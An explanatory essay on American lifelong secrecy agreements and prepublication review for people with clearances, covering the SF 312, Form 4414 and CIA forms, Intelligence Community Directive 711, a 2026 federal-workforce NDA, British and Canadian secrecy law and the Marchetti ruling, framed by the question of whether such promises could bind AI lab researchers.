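# Lifetime secrecy agreements and prepublication review, and whether they could bind AI researchers

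## What must people with access to government secrets sign, and how long does it bind them?

People who gain access to United States government secrets sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which they promise never to reveal those secrets. Unlike many NDAs in business, it has no end date. Many signers also accept prepublication review, which requires them to submit what they write or plan to say in public to an agency for approval before anyone without clearance sees it. This duty also continues after they leave the job, so a woman who left the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1990 and finishes a spy novel in 2026 must still submit the manuscript. The government enforces these promises with civil suits and prosecutions, and it limits the work that some former intelligence officers may do for foreign states.

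This arrangement might also suit the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Researchers move between these labs, often taking with them ideas simple enough to remember. Whether a lifelong promise could keep such ideas from spreading depends on exactly what it forbids, so the wording of the government's agreements matters.

### Classification and clearance

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. The main American rules come from a presidential order, Executive Order 13526 of 2009, though a separate statute makes nuclear weapons information, or Restricted Data, secret from the moment it exists. Casey explains the order's test in *Till Death Do Us Part*, a 2015 law review note on prepublication review. The information must belong to one of eight listed categories, and an official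 must reasonably expect its release to do damage that the official can identify or describe. Information is Confidential if its release would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Officials classify information freely, and Casey cites a government count of more than eighty million classification decisions in 2013.

A security clearance is an official finding that an agency may trust a person with classified information. The government's briefing booklet for new signers, reproduced by the online document archive The Black Vault, lists a clearance as only the first of three requirements for access. The others are a signed NDA and a need to know the particular information for one's work.

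Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified information about intelligence sources and methods, such as the identity of an agent or the way a satellite picks up signals. Agencies share it only with people they have admitted to a named compartment, so a Top Secret clearance alone is not enough.

People who leave an agency still remember its secrets, and the agency can no longer use dismissal, its ordinary means of discipline, against them. Some secrets also stay dangerous for decades. An informant whom the CIA recruited at thirty, for example, may still be at risk at eighty. A contract with no end date partly addresses these problems. It lets the government sue in civil court, where it has to prove less than in a criminal trial, and it lets officials object to a book before it is published.

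### Publishing, passing on and using

A person who leaves with a secret can publish it, pass it privately to someone, or use it in a new job.

If an engineer who knows the weak spot of a classified radar describes it in a memoir, anyone can read it, including her old agency. If she tells a foreign officer, the agency may never hear of it, but at least one other person knows, and there may be a payment or a message for investigators to find. If she instead joins a firm that builds radar jammers and quietly steers her designs toward the weak spot, she may never tell anyone, and her new colleagues would attribute her choices to good instincts.

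These acts can overlap. Most technical work happens in teams, so someone who wants to use a secret method will usually have to explain it to others eventually, and so pass it on. But people can use much valuable knowledge without explaining it, especially the knowledge that an approach has failed and is not worth trying again.

Prepublication review covers only material that authors willingly submit before publishing, as the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, pointed out in a 2022 plan to scale back the system. People who intend to leak do not submit their manuscripts, so review mainly prevents accidental disclosures.

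### The three agreements

Standard Form 312 (SF 312) is the general agreement for classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it is a contract between the United States and an individual employee of the government or of a contractor. People given access to a compartment of sensitive compartmented information (SCI) also sign Form 4414. CIA staff sign the agency's own secrecy agreement when they join.

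| | SF 312 | Form 4414 | CIA secrecy agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Everyone with access to classified information, in government or at a contractor, licensee or grantee | Everyone with access to SCI | CIA employees and others who serve the agency |
| What the signer must keep secret | Classified information, marked or unmarked, written or spoken, including material that awaits a classification decision | SCI, including material that awaits a classification decision | Classified information learned in CIA service |
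| When the duty ends | Never, unless an official releases the signer in writing | The same | The same |
| What the signer must submit | Nothing as a matter of course; the signer must check when uncertain | Any writing, fiction included, that contains SCI, purports to, or describes activities related to it | Anything "intelligence related", fiction included |
| Who gets the proceeds of a breach | The government, if the signer disclosed classified information | The government, for any disclosure that breaks the agreement | The government, for any disclosure that breaks the agreement |
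| Whistleblower wording | Required by spending law, and present | Required by spending law, and present | Required by spending law |

Agencies also add their own agreements. New hires at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, sign SF 312, Form 4414 and an in-house Security Agreement. NSA policies define an NDA as a "lifetime obligation" to protect information and to submit anything meant for publication for review, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026).

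A person who signs the SF 312 accepts its conditions for as long as he has access to classified information and "at all times thereafter". In practice, the duty to keep a fact secret ends if the government declassifies it. The duty under Form 4414 to submit manuscripts for review can last longer, because it depends on what a manuscript is about. A retired analyst may have to submit a chapter on her old work even if every secret in it was declassified long ago.

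The two government-wide forms differ mainly in whether signers may decide for themselves that their writing needs no review. Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* quotes both clauses. An SF 312 signer who is "uncertain about the classification status of information" must confirm with an authorized official that it is unclassified before disclosing it. A former Army logistics officer who is sure that his article on truck maintenance contains nothing classified can therefore publish it without asking anybody, though he bears the risk of being wrong. A Form 4414 signer must submit her writing if it describes activities that produce or relate to SCI, or if she has reason to believe that it derives from SCI, however harmless she thinks it is. She must do this before she shows it to an editor, a co-author or her husband, unless they too have SCI access.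 In return, the agency commits to answering within thirty working days.

The CIA's agreement is broader still. The Knight Institute cites its phrase "intelligence related" as an example of language so vague that former officers cannot tell what it excludes. An opinion piece about a foreign election could arguably qualify. Many agencies' internal policies also demand more than the forms do. Intelligence Community Directive 711, a later attempt to set one standard for all the agencies, requires them to rewrite future NDAs to match it.

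An SF 312 signer also assigns to the government any earnings from disclosing classified information in breach of the agreement. Form 4414 and the CIA agreement cover earnings from any disclosure that breaks their terms, so an author who fails to submit a book for review can lose the royalties even if it contains no classified information. In the 1980 case of Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, the Supreme Court reached that result without relying on such a clause. Signers also acknowledge that they can lose their clearance and their job for a breach, that the government may ask a court to block a disclosure, and that some disclosures are crimes.

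Congress has limited these agreements through a condition attached to its spending laws in almost every year since 1988. The 2026 version bars agencies from spending money to implement or enforce SF 312, Form 4414 or "any other nondisclosure policy, form, or agreement" unless the document contains a set passage on whistleblowing. That wording also covers the CIA's agreement. In the passage, the government affirms that the agreement leaves existing rights intact, including the right to communicate with Congress and to report lawbreaking, gross waste or a specific danger to public safety to an inspector general. The passage creates no new rights and does not permit anyone to take classified information to a newspaper.

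Agencies have been careless about including the required whistleblower notice. NSA inspectors reported in August 2026 that SF 312 and Form 4414 carried the current text, but that of five agreements the NSA had written itself, one had only part of the wording and four did not mention whistleblowers. The agency could not produce a list of its NDAs. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Anti-gag Clauses* reports similar gaps at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, under a separate statute that requires the same kind of notice. Someone who signs an agreement without the full notice may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the law lets her report nothing to anyone, and she may well act on that belief.

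The central promise in each of the three forms is not to divulge or disclose secrets. That covers publishing a secret or telling it to even one person, but it does not obviously cover using it without disclosing it, as a radar engineer might do to design a better jammer. Nor would the clauses on proceeds take her salary, because she has earned it without disclosing anything. Federal ethics rules forbid employees to exploit nonpublic information for private gain, but they apply only to people still in government service. The gap has perhaps mattered less to the intelligence agencies than one might expect, because much of the legitimate demand for an ex-officer's secret knowledge comes from contractors whose staff also have clearances, and the agencies have little reason to object to its use there.

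### From a few CIA officers to millions of people

After the Second World War, by the Knight Institute's account, the system applied only to a limited number of intelligence employees who knew the most closely held secrets. President Reagan greatly expanded it. On March 11, 1983, he issued National Security Decision Directive 84, which required government and contractor employees to sign an NDA before they could access classified information. People with SCI access had to sign a separate form, a forerunner of today's Form 4414. Reagan also wanted to extend lifelong prepublication review to SCI holders across the government, but he shelved that plan in 1984 after Congress objected. The SCI forms already in use had their own submission clause, though, and agencies kept collecting signatures.

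Congress wanted to know how many people this involved. Officials from its auditing arm, the General Accounting Office, testified later in the decade that they had sent the agencies four questionnaires since 1983. The office put the number of agency employees with SCI access at about 119,000 at the time of Reagan's directive. Richard Willard, a Justice Department official, assured Congress that these employees were a very small fraction of everyone with access to classified information.

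Thirty years later the totals were much larger. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, nearly 5 million cleared people had to sign SF 312 in 2013. The Knight Institute wrote in 2022 that millions of former government employees, by one estimate more than 1.5 percent of the US population, were subject to some kind of prepublication review. Some of them had never seen classified information.

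The 119,000 were people with SCI access at one moment, while the later estimate covers every sort of review duty, so dividing one by the other would exaggerate the growth. The estimate also works out at about 5 million people, which is close to the number who held clearances in 2013, so it may be a count of current holders mislabeled as former ones. If so, the true number of people still under a lifelong promise is probably higher, since people leave every year and remain bound. But many of them have signed only SF 312, which has a milder duty to check. The agencies seem unable to settle the matter. When the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union asked them for basic statistics on prepublication review, many appeared to have none.

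### The 2026 form for the whole federal workforce

All these agreements cover secrets in the strict sense, but in May 2026 the Trump administration proposed one for ordinary government business. The Office of Personnel Management's draft *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026), which any federal agency could choose to use, covered "all non-public, confidential, or proprietary information", including internal operations, personnel matters, procurement and unfinished policy papers. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s NDAs for Federal Employees Would Hide Workplace Abuses* (2026), a critical commentary, estimated that it could have reached roughly 2 million civilian employees.

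The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes personnel rules for the civil service, justified the draft by citing officials' leaks of planned immigration raids, the January 2026 raid on Venezuela before it took place, and personal details of about 4,500 immigration enforcement employees. OPM said the NDA would only record duties that employees already had.

Opponents disputed this. In a joint comment with other groups, Protect Democracy (2026) objected that the definition had no outer limit, that employees would stay silent to be safe, and that the duty would continue for five years after they left. The last point is the hardest to reconcile with OPM's account, because former employees would have needed written approval before disclosing covered information, which seems to go beyond a reminder of existing law. Wagner (2026) reported in *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups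 urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan* that OPM had received more than 30,000 comments by the end of June.

OPM went ahead and in July gave itself the power to remove workers who violate an NDA or refuse to comply with one, through a procedure that bypasses most of their appeal rights, according to Government Executive (2026). House Democrats responded with bills. FEDmanager's *House Democrats Move to Block Federal Worker NDA Restrictions* describes one that would have restricted the NDAs that agencies can require. Wagner (2026), in *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*, describes another that would have denied OPM the money to finish the form or put it into effect.

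OPM finalized a weaker version of the form on December 7, 2026, after making what it called "substantial revisions" (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump admin signs off on NDA for federal employees*). According to *Over 31,000 Public Comments Later, Federal Employee Disclosure Form Still Draws Criticism* (Scott, 2026), the form is now called an "Acknowledgment and Certification of Nondisclosure Obligations", the material it covers is now called "Protected Government Information", and the five-year clause is gone. Agencies don't have to use the form. An agency that adopts it can make signing a condition of access to sensitive information, and employees who refuse could be reassigned or dismissed if their work requires that access, according to WDBO's *Trump administration lets agencies offer nondisclosure certification* (2026). OPM says the final text preserves whistleblower protections, but Max Stier,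 who heads the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes better government, still expects it to discourage lawful disclosures. The form replaces none of the older agreements, and it is unclear how many agencies will adopt it.

The clause that was dropped covered former employees. The government could not keep even a five-year duty of secrecy for unclassified information, though it has had a permanent one for classified information for decades.

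### Britain and Canada

In Britain, a criminal statute imposes the lifelong duty, whether or not the person signs anything. Under section 1 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, current and former members of the security and intelligence services commit an offense if they disclose, without lawful authority, any information about security or intelligence that they obtained through their work. Prosecutors do not have to show that the disclosure did any harm, although they do for most other officials and for government contractors. Ministers can extend the stricter rule to someone outside the services by serving a renewable five-year notice, and the duty to protect what the person learned in that time continues after the notice ends. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Officials who say they "signed the Official Secrets Act" have signed an acknowledgment of it.

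The statute has no clause on royalties, but in 2000 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, allowed the government to claim what a publisher still owed George Blake, a former intelligence officer and Soviet spy, for his memoirs. The judges relied on the undertaking Blake had signed when he joined, so the contract gave the government a claim that the statute did not.

Canada has a category of "persons permanently bound to secrecy", created in 2001 by the Security of Information Act (renamed the Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act in 2024). Current and former members of listed intelligence bodies belong to it automatically, and the government can add other individuals by serving them with a notice in person. The duty lasts as long as Britain's but is narrower, applying to "special operational information", which includes the identities of confidential sources, the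 targets of covert operations and the means of breaking codes. A person in the category who communicates or confirms such information without authority faces up to fourteen years in prison. A false statement that would have revealed such information had it been true can also be a crime, with a maximum sentence of just under five years.

Canadian law also allows a public-interest defense, which the British Act lacks. Before going public, the accused must normally have taken the concern to a senior official and then to an independent review body, and have waited a reasonable time for an answer. As in the American forms, the offenses in both countries require disclosure. The permanent-secrecy provisions would not apply to a former Canadian codebreaker who used her knowledge at a private firm unless she communicated or confirmed information.

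## How does prepublication review work, and how well is it run?

Until 2024, every American intelligence agency ran prepublication review by its own rules. A Defense Department official might have to submit an essay that a State Department official with a similar clearance could publish without review, and one agency might review a document in two weeks while another took two months. The House and Senate intelligence committees asked for a common policy in 2017. The House committee was aware of complaints that review was unfair, slow and burdensome, and that some people were "opting out" of it as a result, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pre-Publication Review Must Be Timely & Fair, Says HPSCI*.

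Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, issued a common policy, Intelligence Community Directive 711, on July 12, 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has released the full text and a later memo, *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711, Prepublication Reviews* (2025), which addresses the directive's most disputed clause.

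### Who must submit, and what

The directive applies to anyone who has ever handled classified intelligence through access sponsored by an intelligence agency. Current employees submit their work to their own agency, and former employees submit theirs to the last intelligence agency that employed them. Contractors and congressional aides submit theirs to the agency that sponsored their clearance.

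Members of Congress sign these agreements too, as Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway pointed out in Just Security's *The ODNI's New and Disappointing Prepublication Review Process*. Both are law professors and former national security officials who have criticized the system for nearly a decade. By their reading, a senator who had seen the relevant secrets would have to send any remarks criticizing the CIA's overseas prisons to the CIA first, unless she made them on the Senate floor. The directive doesn't seem to cover many White House aides and State Department officials, because their clearances came from outside the intelligence agencies. They remain under older and less consistent rules.

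The duty covers nearly every form of writing and prepared speech, including fiction, résumés, social media posts and remarks for a panel discussion. An author must submit the material before showing it to anyone without the right access, even her own lawyer, as is also the case under Form 4414.

A former analyst must submit only material that a "fully-informed person" with access to classified intelligence "might reasonably deem to contain or be derived from" it. Goldsmith and Hathaway thought nobody could apply this test. The analyst knows what she learned at work, but she doesn't know what other agencies have classified on the same subject, so she can't predict what a fully informed person would think of her article. They argued that the clause, taken literally, would require her to submit almost anything with a conceivable link to government work. They expected harmless submissions to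 overwhelm the agencies, and many authors to ignore the rule or interpret it for themselves.

A reply from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, disagreed in Just Security in October 2024. It took "fully-informed" to describe someone who knows the contents of the intelligence she had access to, not every related fact the government holds. On that reading, the test was a clear improvement, because many agencies had been requiring review of far more material. ODNI's own policy had covered anything that discussed national security, and the FBI's had covered all information that its employees created or acquired in connection with their duties.

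Both sides wanted official guidance, and Haines issued it on January 17, 2025, three days before the administration changed. Under her memo, authors who think their material is unclassified must still submit it if they believe that "an informed intelligence professional might reasonably conclude otherwise". Suppose the government has officially admitted that it tracked a foreign submarine. A former officer who only repeats the admission does not have to submit anything. If he adds an explanation of how the Navy probably did it, he should submit, since a knowledgeable colleague might think the method is still secret.

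This is close to what the Brennan Center had in mind. *A Step in the Right Direction for Prepublication Review* (Goldsmith and Hathaway, Just Security, 2025) called it a major improvement, though still vague. The test now seems to depend on what the author believes, which she can at least know. But if she skips review and turns out to have published a secret, she can still face a lawsuit or prosecution.

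### The timetable

Suppose a former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the military, writes a 900-word article about a foreign missile test and later a book about her career. Some of what she knows came from the CIA, so the DIA has to consult it both times. The directive sets these targets:

| Step | Article | Book |
|---|---|---|
| The DIA refers the text to the CIA | 10 business days from receipt | 15 days from receipt |
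| The CIA replies to the DIA | 15 business days from referral | 45 days from referral |
| The DIA answers the author | 30 business days from receipt | 90 days from receipt |
| The author appeals, if refused | 60 business days from refusal | 60 business days from refusal |
| The DIA decides the appeal | 30 business days from appeal | 30 business days from appeal |

If each agency takes the full time its target allows, the DIA hears from the CIA on the twenty-fifth business day and has five more to finish its answer on the article. The author gets that answer six weeks after submitting, when the missile test is no longer news. If the DIA refuses and she appeals two weeks later, she gets a final decision fourteen weeks after submitting the piece. Agencies are supposed to handle short, urgent items "as expeditiously as practicable", but the directive sets no specific deadline for them.

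For the book, referral and reply can take sixty of the ninety days, which leaves thirty for the DIA's own work. The directive specifies business days for short items but only "days" for long ones, so ninety days could mean about thirteen weeks if they are calendar days, or eighteen if they are business days, which the DIA uses in its own estimates. If the author then spends four weeks preparing an appeal, she gets a final decision after about twenty-three weeks on the shorter count or twenty-eight on the longer one.

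None of these deadlines binds an agency. The DIA only has to "strive" to answer the author on time, and the CIA only has to "make every effort" to reply to the DIA. The only consequences of a late CIA reply are that the CIA must notify the DIA every ten days, or every thirty for a book, and the DIA must send the author an update every four weeks. The DIA may not give its answer until every agency it consulted has replied, and the author may not treat silence as permission. The directive also creates no rights that the author could enforce in court.

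An outsider who wants a government document is in some ways better placed than the employee who wrote it. Bailey (2017), in *Reform of the Intelligence Community Prepublication Review*, imagines an employee and a journalist who both want the same unclassified document, which the employee wrote. The employee has to go through prepublication review, while the journalist can use the Freedom of Information Act, which generally gives agencies twenty working days to respond. Agencies often miss that deadline too, but the journalist can then sue.

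### The answer, the appeal and the author's protection

The agency must send the author one written answer that combines the objections of everyone it consulted. The answer must mark which parts she may publish unchanged, which she must change and which she may not disclose. Officials must record their reasons, but as the Brennan Center noted, they don't have to share them with her. She may point out earlier official releases of the same facts. Reviewers may help her find unclassified wording for a passage, but they don't have to.

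Reviewers may also ask her to remove unclassified information that some other law restricts, such as private details about a colleague. It is unclear whether they can withhold approval if she refuses. The Brennan Center paper argues that they should not, because only national security can justify stopping a publication in advance.

Every agency must now offer an appeal, decided by a different official from the one who made the original decision. At least half of the agencies' earlier policies offered no appeal. But the appeal stays within the agency, which chooses how to run it and what the author has to prove.

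Approval now gives authors some protection. Previously, an agency could approve a book, decide later that it contained a secret, and punish the author, for example by revoking their clearance. The directive forbids intelligence agencies from doing this. It does not bind the Justice Department, which could still prosecute, although ODNI expects prosecutors would take the approval into account.

Other rules deal with leaks and political interference during the review. Only officials needed for the review may see a manuscript, and they may not pass it around. Goldsmith and Hathaway count this rule among the directive's improvements, and one of them had found that a submitted book manuscript had circulated far beyond its reviewers. Reviews must also be free of political bias. White House officials had held up the memoir of John Bolton, a former national security adviser, after a career reviewer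 found nothing classified left in it. But that review took place entirely within the White House, where the directive may not apply.

### How agencies have applied the directive

The directive still appears to be in force. ODNI's public list of directives included it in July 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, an independent list, marks two other directives from Haines's time as withdrawn in January 2025 but has no such note beside this one.

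Agencies had until January 2025 to bring their policies into line with the directive, and the DIA has visibly tried to. Its public guidance, *Prepublication Review*, cites the directive and offers the same 60 business days to appeal. The agency promises to acknowledge a submission within five business days and estimates that review will take up to 15 business days for articles and other short items, up to 20 for technical items such as charts and data, and about 30 to 90 for books and other long or complex work.

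On these estimates, the analyst's article would come back in half the time the directive allows. But the DIA reviews official products first and warns that staff shortages, workload, lapses in government funding and consultation with other agencies can all add time. Consultation alone can take 25 business days under the directive, so the 15-day estimate is probably realistic only for pieces the DIA can judge by itself. The DIA also plans to update waiting authors every 30 business days, or six weeks, although the directive requires an update every four weeks.

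Other agencies allow different amounts of time for review. The National Security Agency's policy allowed up to 25 business days in late 2024, according to NSA's *Prepublication Review*. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, allows itself "a minimum of 30 business days", so its authors should expect to wait at least as long as the directive's target for finishing a review.

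The CIA sets no deadline for its reviews. In its guidance for authors, *Prepublication Classification Review Board*, it warns that even a routine résumé may take several weeks or months, and it asks people to submit no more than two résumés or similar items a year. It reviews tattoos as well as writing. Officers don't have to submit writing about gardening, wine tasting, stamp collecting or sports, but they must submit anything "intelligence related", including commentary on foreign events of intelligence interest.

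This is much broader than the test in Directive 711, which lets an agency demand all of a person's intelligence-related writing only if that person has disclosed secrets or evaded review before. The broader test may still be lawful, because the directive leaves existing agreements in force and CIA officers signed one with the broader wording. People bound by an old agreement can ask to replace it with a new one that matches the directive. The CIA's guidance omits both this option and the right to appeal, so a former officer who relies on the guidance could easily miss them.

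### How long reviews take

Official figures on how long reviews take are scarce. A draft report by the CIA's inspector general put the average for a book-length manuscript at a year, according to The Intercept (2019). Hillary Clinton's memoir took seven weeks, and that of James Comey, the former FBI director, took eight. Neither author had worked for the CIA, so part of the difference may come from the agencies and the material involved. But emails released after a lawsuit show that superiors pressed the reviewers to finish both books quickly, so rank probably helped too.

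The CIA calculated in 2015 that its average reviewer inspected and researched more than 736 pages a day, according to ClearanceJobs, a site for workers with security clearances. Over an eight-hour day, that is about forty seconds a page. Either much of the material needs little thought, or reviewers have far too much to do. At that pace one person could review a 300-page book in half a day, so a year-long review must be almost entirely waiting, even if several people read the book.

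The number of books has also grown. *The "Right to Write" in the Information Age* (Rebecca H., 2016), an article in a CIA journal, called the memoirs retired officers had published since the September 2001 attacks "a veritable cottage industry".

Pentagon records show that one prepublication review took more than a year. *Skinwalkers at the Pentagon*, a book about a secret government UFO program, went to the Defense Department in March 2020. The department's review office sent the manuscript to several agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Air Force. None seems to have raised a substantive objection, according to The Black Vault's *New Documents Detail Slow, Multi-Agency Vetting of "Skinwalkers at the Pentagon"*.

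All this evidence predates the directive. Agencies must now log the date, length, referrals and outcome of every submission and send their figures to ODNI each year. ODNI must audit each agency at least once every five years. These records could show whether reviews have become faster, but the directive does not require anyone to publish them.

### What reviewers take out

Authors also complain about inconsistent decisions. Casey's law review note, which compares the agencies' policies with authors' experience, opens with Anthony Shaffer, a retired Army Reserve officer who wrote a memoir about his work with the DIA after 2001. His Army superiors approved the manuscript, but the DIA objected once the book was in print, and in 2010 the Pentagon bought and destroyed about 9,500 copies. Some uncensored copies had already gone out when the publisher issued a censored edition, so anyone with both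 could see what the government wanted to hide. The directive addresses this kind of failure by requiring agencies to consult each other and send a single answer, but this works only if the first agency realizes which others to consult.

Mark Fallon, a former special agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, had to cut already public material from *Unjustifiable Means*, his book about American torture. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law reported that the purpose was to "protect the government from embarrassment". Fallon sits on the center's advisory council, so this is largely his own account. Reviewers can also have a formal reason to remove public facts. A leaked secret stays classified until an authorized official declassifies it, and a former insider who repeats it may confirm it.

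Still, José Rodriguez, who had run the CIA's clandestine service, defended the agency's methods in his memoir, which received far less scrutiny, according to a Washington Post report cited by The Intercept. The contrast shows why authors suspect that reviewers favor those who praise their agency, especially when agencies need not explain their decisions, but two books are not enough to establish it.

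### Zachary Young's manuscript

In the summer of 2026, the CIA's Author Review Office told Zachary Young and his publisher to delete the entire manuscript of his book *American Spy*, according to *CIA Demands Navy Vet Delete Entire Manuscript for Book Detailing of CNN Trial* (Fondacaro, 2026). Young, a Navy veteran who had worked for the CIA, won a defamation case against CNN in 2025, and his CIA work became public during the case. He then wrote the book with Scott McEwen. Fondacaro, who obtained a copy of the office's letter, writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site that campaigns against what it sees as media bias and censorship.

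The Justice Department also became involved. In a June 26 letter obtained by Fox News, Alexander Haas, a senior lawyer at the department, wrote that the subject of the manuscript included "classified or other sensitive national security information". He warned that publication without review could lead to civil suits and a referral for possible prosecution. He added that the government would be entitled to a constructive trust over Young's earnings, a court order that treats the proceeds of a breach as belonging to the wronged party. The publisher, HarperCollins, put the book on hold, although it was not a party to Young's secrecy agreement.

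Young says that he cooperated from the start and that the CIA has never identified a classified passage. If he is right, the agency has not given him the answer the directive requires, with the objectionable parts marked. Haas's letter suggests instead that the government never had a proper chance to review the text. The CIA may also be objecting to how Young handled the draft. Its rules forbid authors to show a draft to a co-author or publisher before approval, which could explain why it ordered everyone to delete their copies but did not discuss particular pages.

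*CIA Issues Contradictory Letters Shooting Down CNN Defamation Tell-All Book* (Fondacaro, 2026) reported that at the end of July the agency was still refusing permission, and Young was accusing it of sending him contradictory letters. It is unclear from the public evidence whether the manuscript contains secrets, but the government stopped the book with two letters before any judge had considered the matter.

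### Delay, silence and people who turn down the job

Delay hurts most when an author wants to comment on current events. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review* points out that articles often come out long after the debates they were meant to join. Some authors therefore give up, and others publish without submitting their work for review, which makes an accidental disclosure more likely.

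According to the Brennan Center, many people, including one of its own authors, have declined national security posts because of the lifelong duty to submit their writing for review. A scholar or journalist who expects to write about foreign policy for another thirty years has good reason to hesitate over a two-year government post. Nobody seems to have counted such refusals, and lawyers who write about free speech are probably more deterred by the duty than most applicants.

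Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst whom the White House removed from the National Security Council staff in April 2025, thinks review has little to do with why so many former officials are silent now. In *The Censorship Machine*, Curlee (2026) writes that her essay, a fierce attack on the administration, passed the CIA's review board. She says the board removes only classified information, and she thinks the censorship happens because "the author never writes the essay in the first place".

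Since January 2025 the administration has driven thousands of national security professionals out of their jobs, but by Curlee's count only a handful have criticized it on the record under their own names. She attributes this mostly to worries about work. Those who stay in government can lose their jobs, and channels for appeal are overloaded or weakened. Most national security jobs outside government require a clearance, and the president has revoked the clearances of named individuals, including 50 in an order on his first day in office. One lawyer on a later list regained his ten months after the list came out, under a court order that the government is appealing. Contractors that depend on federal money are wary of hiring anyone the White House dislikes. Think tanks and charities, where critics might once have found jobs, are short of money and afraid of investigation. Curlee applied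 for jobs for nine months without getting an interview.

Her comparison between those who lost their jobs and those who spoke out is rough, because many of the people she counts may never have wanted to speak publicly and some may have spoken anonymously. One approved essay doesn't show that the board treats everyone fairly, and Young would certainly dispute that it does. But its approval is hard to reconcile with the idea that the CIA simply blocks criticism of the president. Her account also suggests that an employer's power over former staff depends heavily on whether it can affect their next job. In a field where most employers need the government's goodwill, people may stay silent even when their agreements would let them speak.

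### The case for broad review, and proposals to narrow it

The agencies' best argument for wide review is that authors often can't tell what is secret. Facts that are harmless separately can do damage in combination, which the CIA calls the "mosaic effect". A former officer might mention a city in one chapter and a date in another, without knowing that together they identify an informant run by a different office. Goldsmith and Hathaway accept that an author can unknowingly reveal a secret this way.

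The CIA also presents review as a service to authors, a "safe harbor" from legal liability. The chairman of its review board called reviewers "another set of eyes", according to Intelligence Community News' *How the CIA's Publications Review Board safeguards the nation*. That description is fair when reviewers are quick and suggest other wording, but less so when they take a year or refuse to explain their decisions. The mosaic argument is a reason to show reviewers a lot of material, but not to let them hold it indefinitely.

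The Knight Institute would give agencies three days to review a text of fewer than 1,500 words, fourteen days for one of up to 10,000 and thirty days for anything longer. The analyst's 900-word article would come back within three days instead of six weeks. Some reformers would enforce the deadlines by treating a missed one as approval, or at least as a waiver of the agency's right to punish the author administratively.

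Under automatic approval, an office with too few reviewers might let a real secret through because a deadline had passed, or might refuse every difficult manuscript on the last day to protect itself. A waiver of punishment is safer for the government, but it would mean little to retired authors, who have no job to lose and often no clearance. Either policy would probably require more reviewers and a firm limit on how long other agencies can take to reply, since much of the delay comes from waiting for them.

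The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Prepublication review can't improve while overclassification surges* argues that review will stay unwieldy as long as agencies classify more information every year, much of it needlessly. Each unnecessary secret is one more thing that reviewers must check for and authors might disclose by mistake. Classifying less would help everyone involved, but it is the slowest remedy because it depends on the habits of the many officials who classify documents.

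Goldsmith and Hathaway, the Knight Institute and a Brennan Center paper all propose requiring review only from people who have held a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information within the past ten years. Everyone else could publish without review, though publishing classified information would still be a crime. Reviewers could then concentrate on the people most likely to know secrets that still matter.

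Because some secrets last longer than ten years, Goldsmith and Hathaway would allow exceptions for a few especially sensitive programs. They also suggest making review voluntary after a decade and guaranteeing that nobody could be punished, even criminally, for publishing what the agency had cleared. Former officers who are unsure about a passage would then have a strong reason to submit it. They lack that reason now because they can still be prosecuted for publishing approved material.

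## Why have courts upheld these controls?

American judges rarely allow prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it happens rather than penalties afterwards. In June 1971, the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to block publication, even though the man who leaked the documents had promised to protect them. Ten months later, the same administration asked a federal judge in Virginia to stop a former CIA officer from publishing a magazine article, and the judge agreed.

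The officer had signed a secrecy agreement with the government, while the newspapers had made no such promise. Courts have relied on that difference for more than fifty years, though they have not always agreed on how much of the right to speak a person gives up by signing.

### Marchetti: a promise with limits

Victor Marchetti spent almost fourteen years at the CIA and became executive assistant to its deputy director. After he resigned in 1969, he wrote a spy novel and criticized the agency in a magazine. In March 1972 he offered an article about his experiences to *Esquire* and six other publishers. The government said the article contained classified information about sources, methods and operations. The trial judge ordered Marchetti to submit anything he wrote about intelligence, including fiction, thirty days before releasing it, and to release none of it without approval.

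Marchetti appealed, citing the Pentagon Papers decision. Chief Judge Haynsworth (1972), in *United States of America v. Victor L. Marchetti*, upheld most of the order for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Virginia and Maryland. Marchetti had learned the secrets in a position of trust, under a contract to keep them. He could have refused to sign, but then the CIA would not have hired him or told him anything. Haynsworth thought the law would probably have implied a promise of secrecy even without a written one. He also decided that a leak could do too much harm for the government to rely on the threat of prosecution alone.

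But the ruling let the CIA withhold approval only for classified information that Marchetti had learned at the agency and that was not already public. The agency had to answer within thirty days, and Marchetti could challenge a refusal in court. Haynsworth wrote that by signing, Marchetti "did not surrender his First Amendment right of free speech". The agreement was enforceable because, within these limits, it did not violate that right.

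The court gave less weight to an oath that Marchetti had signed when he left the CIA. It barred him from disclosing unclassified facts about the agency as well as secrets, including to "any future governmental or private employer." Haynsworth said the court would not enforce the part about unclassified facts because it violated the First Amendment. He added that the whole oath was probably unenforceable as a contract, since the CIA seemed to have given Marchetti nothing in return. The court instead held him to the promise he had made when he joined, in exchange for a job and access to secrets.

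Under this ruling, a judge could ask whether a passage was classified and whether it had already become public, but not whether it deserved to be classified. Judge Craven, who otherwise agreed, objected that courts could protect reasonable secrets without also protecting "the frivolous and the absurd".

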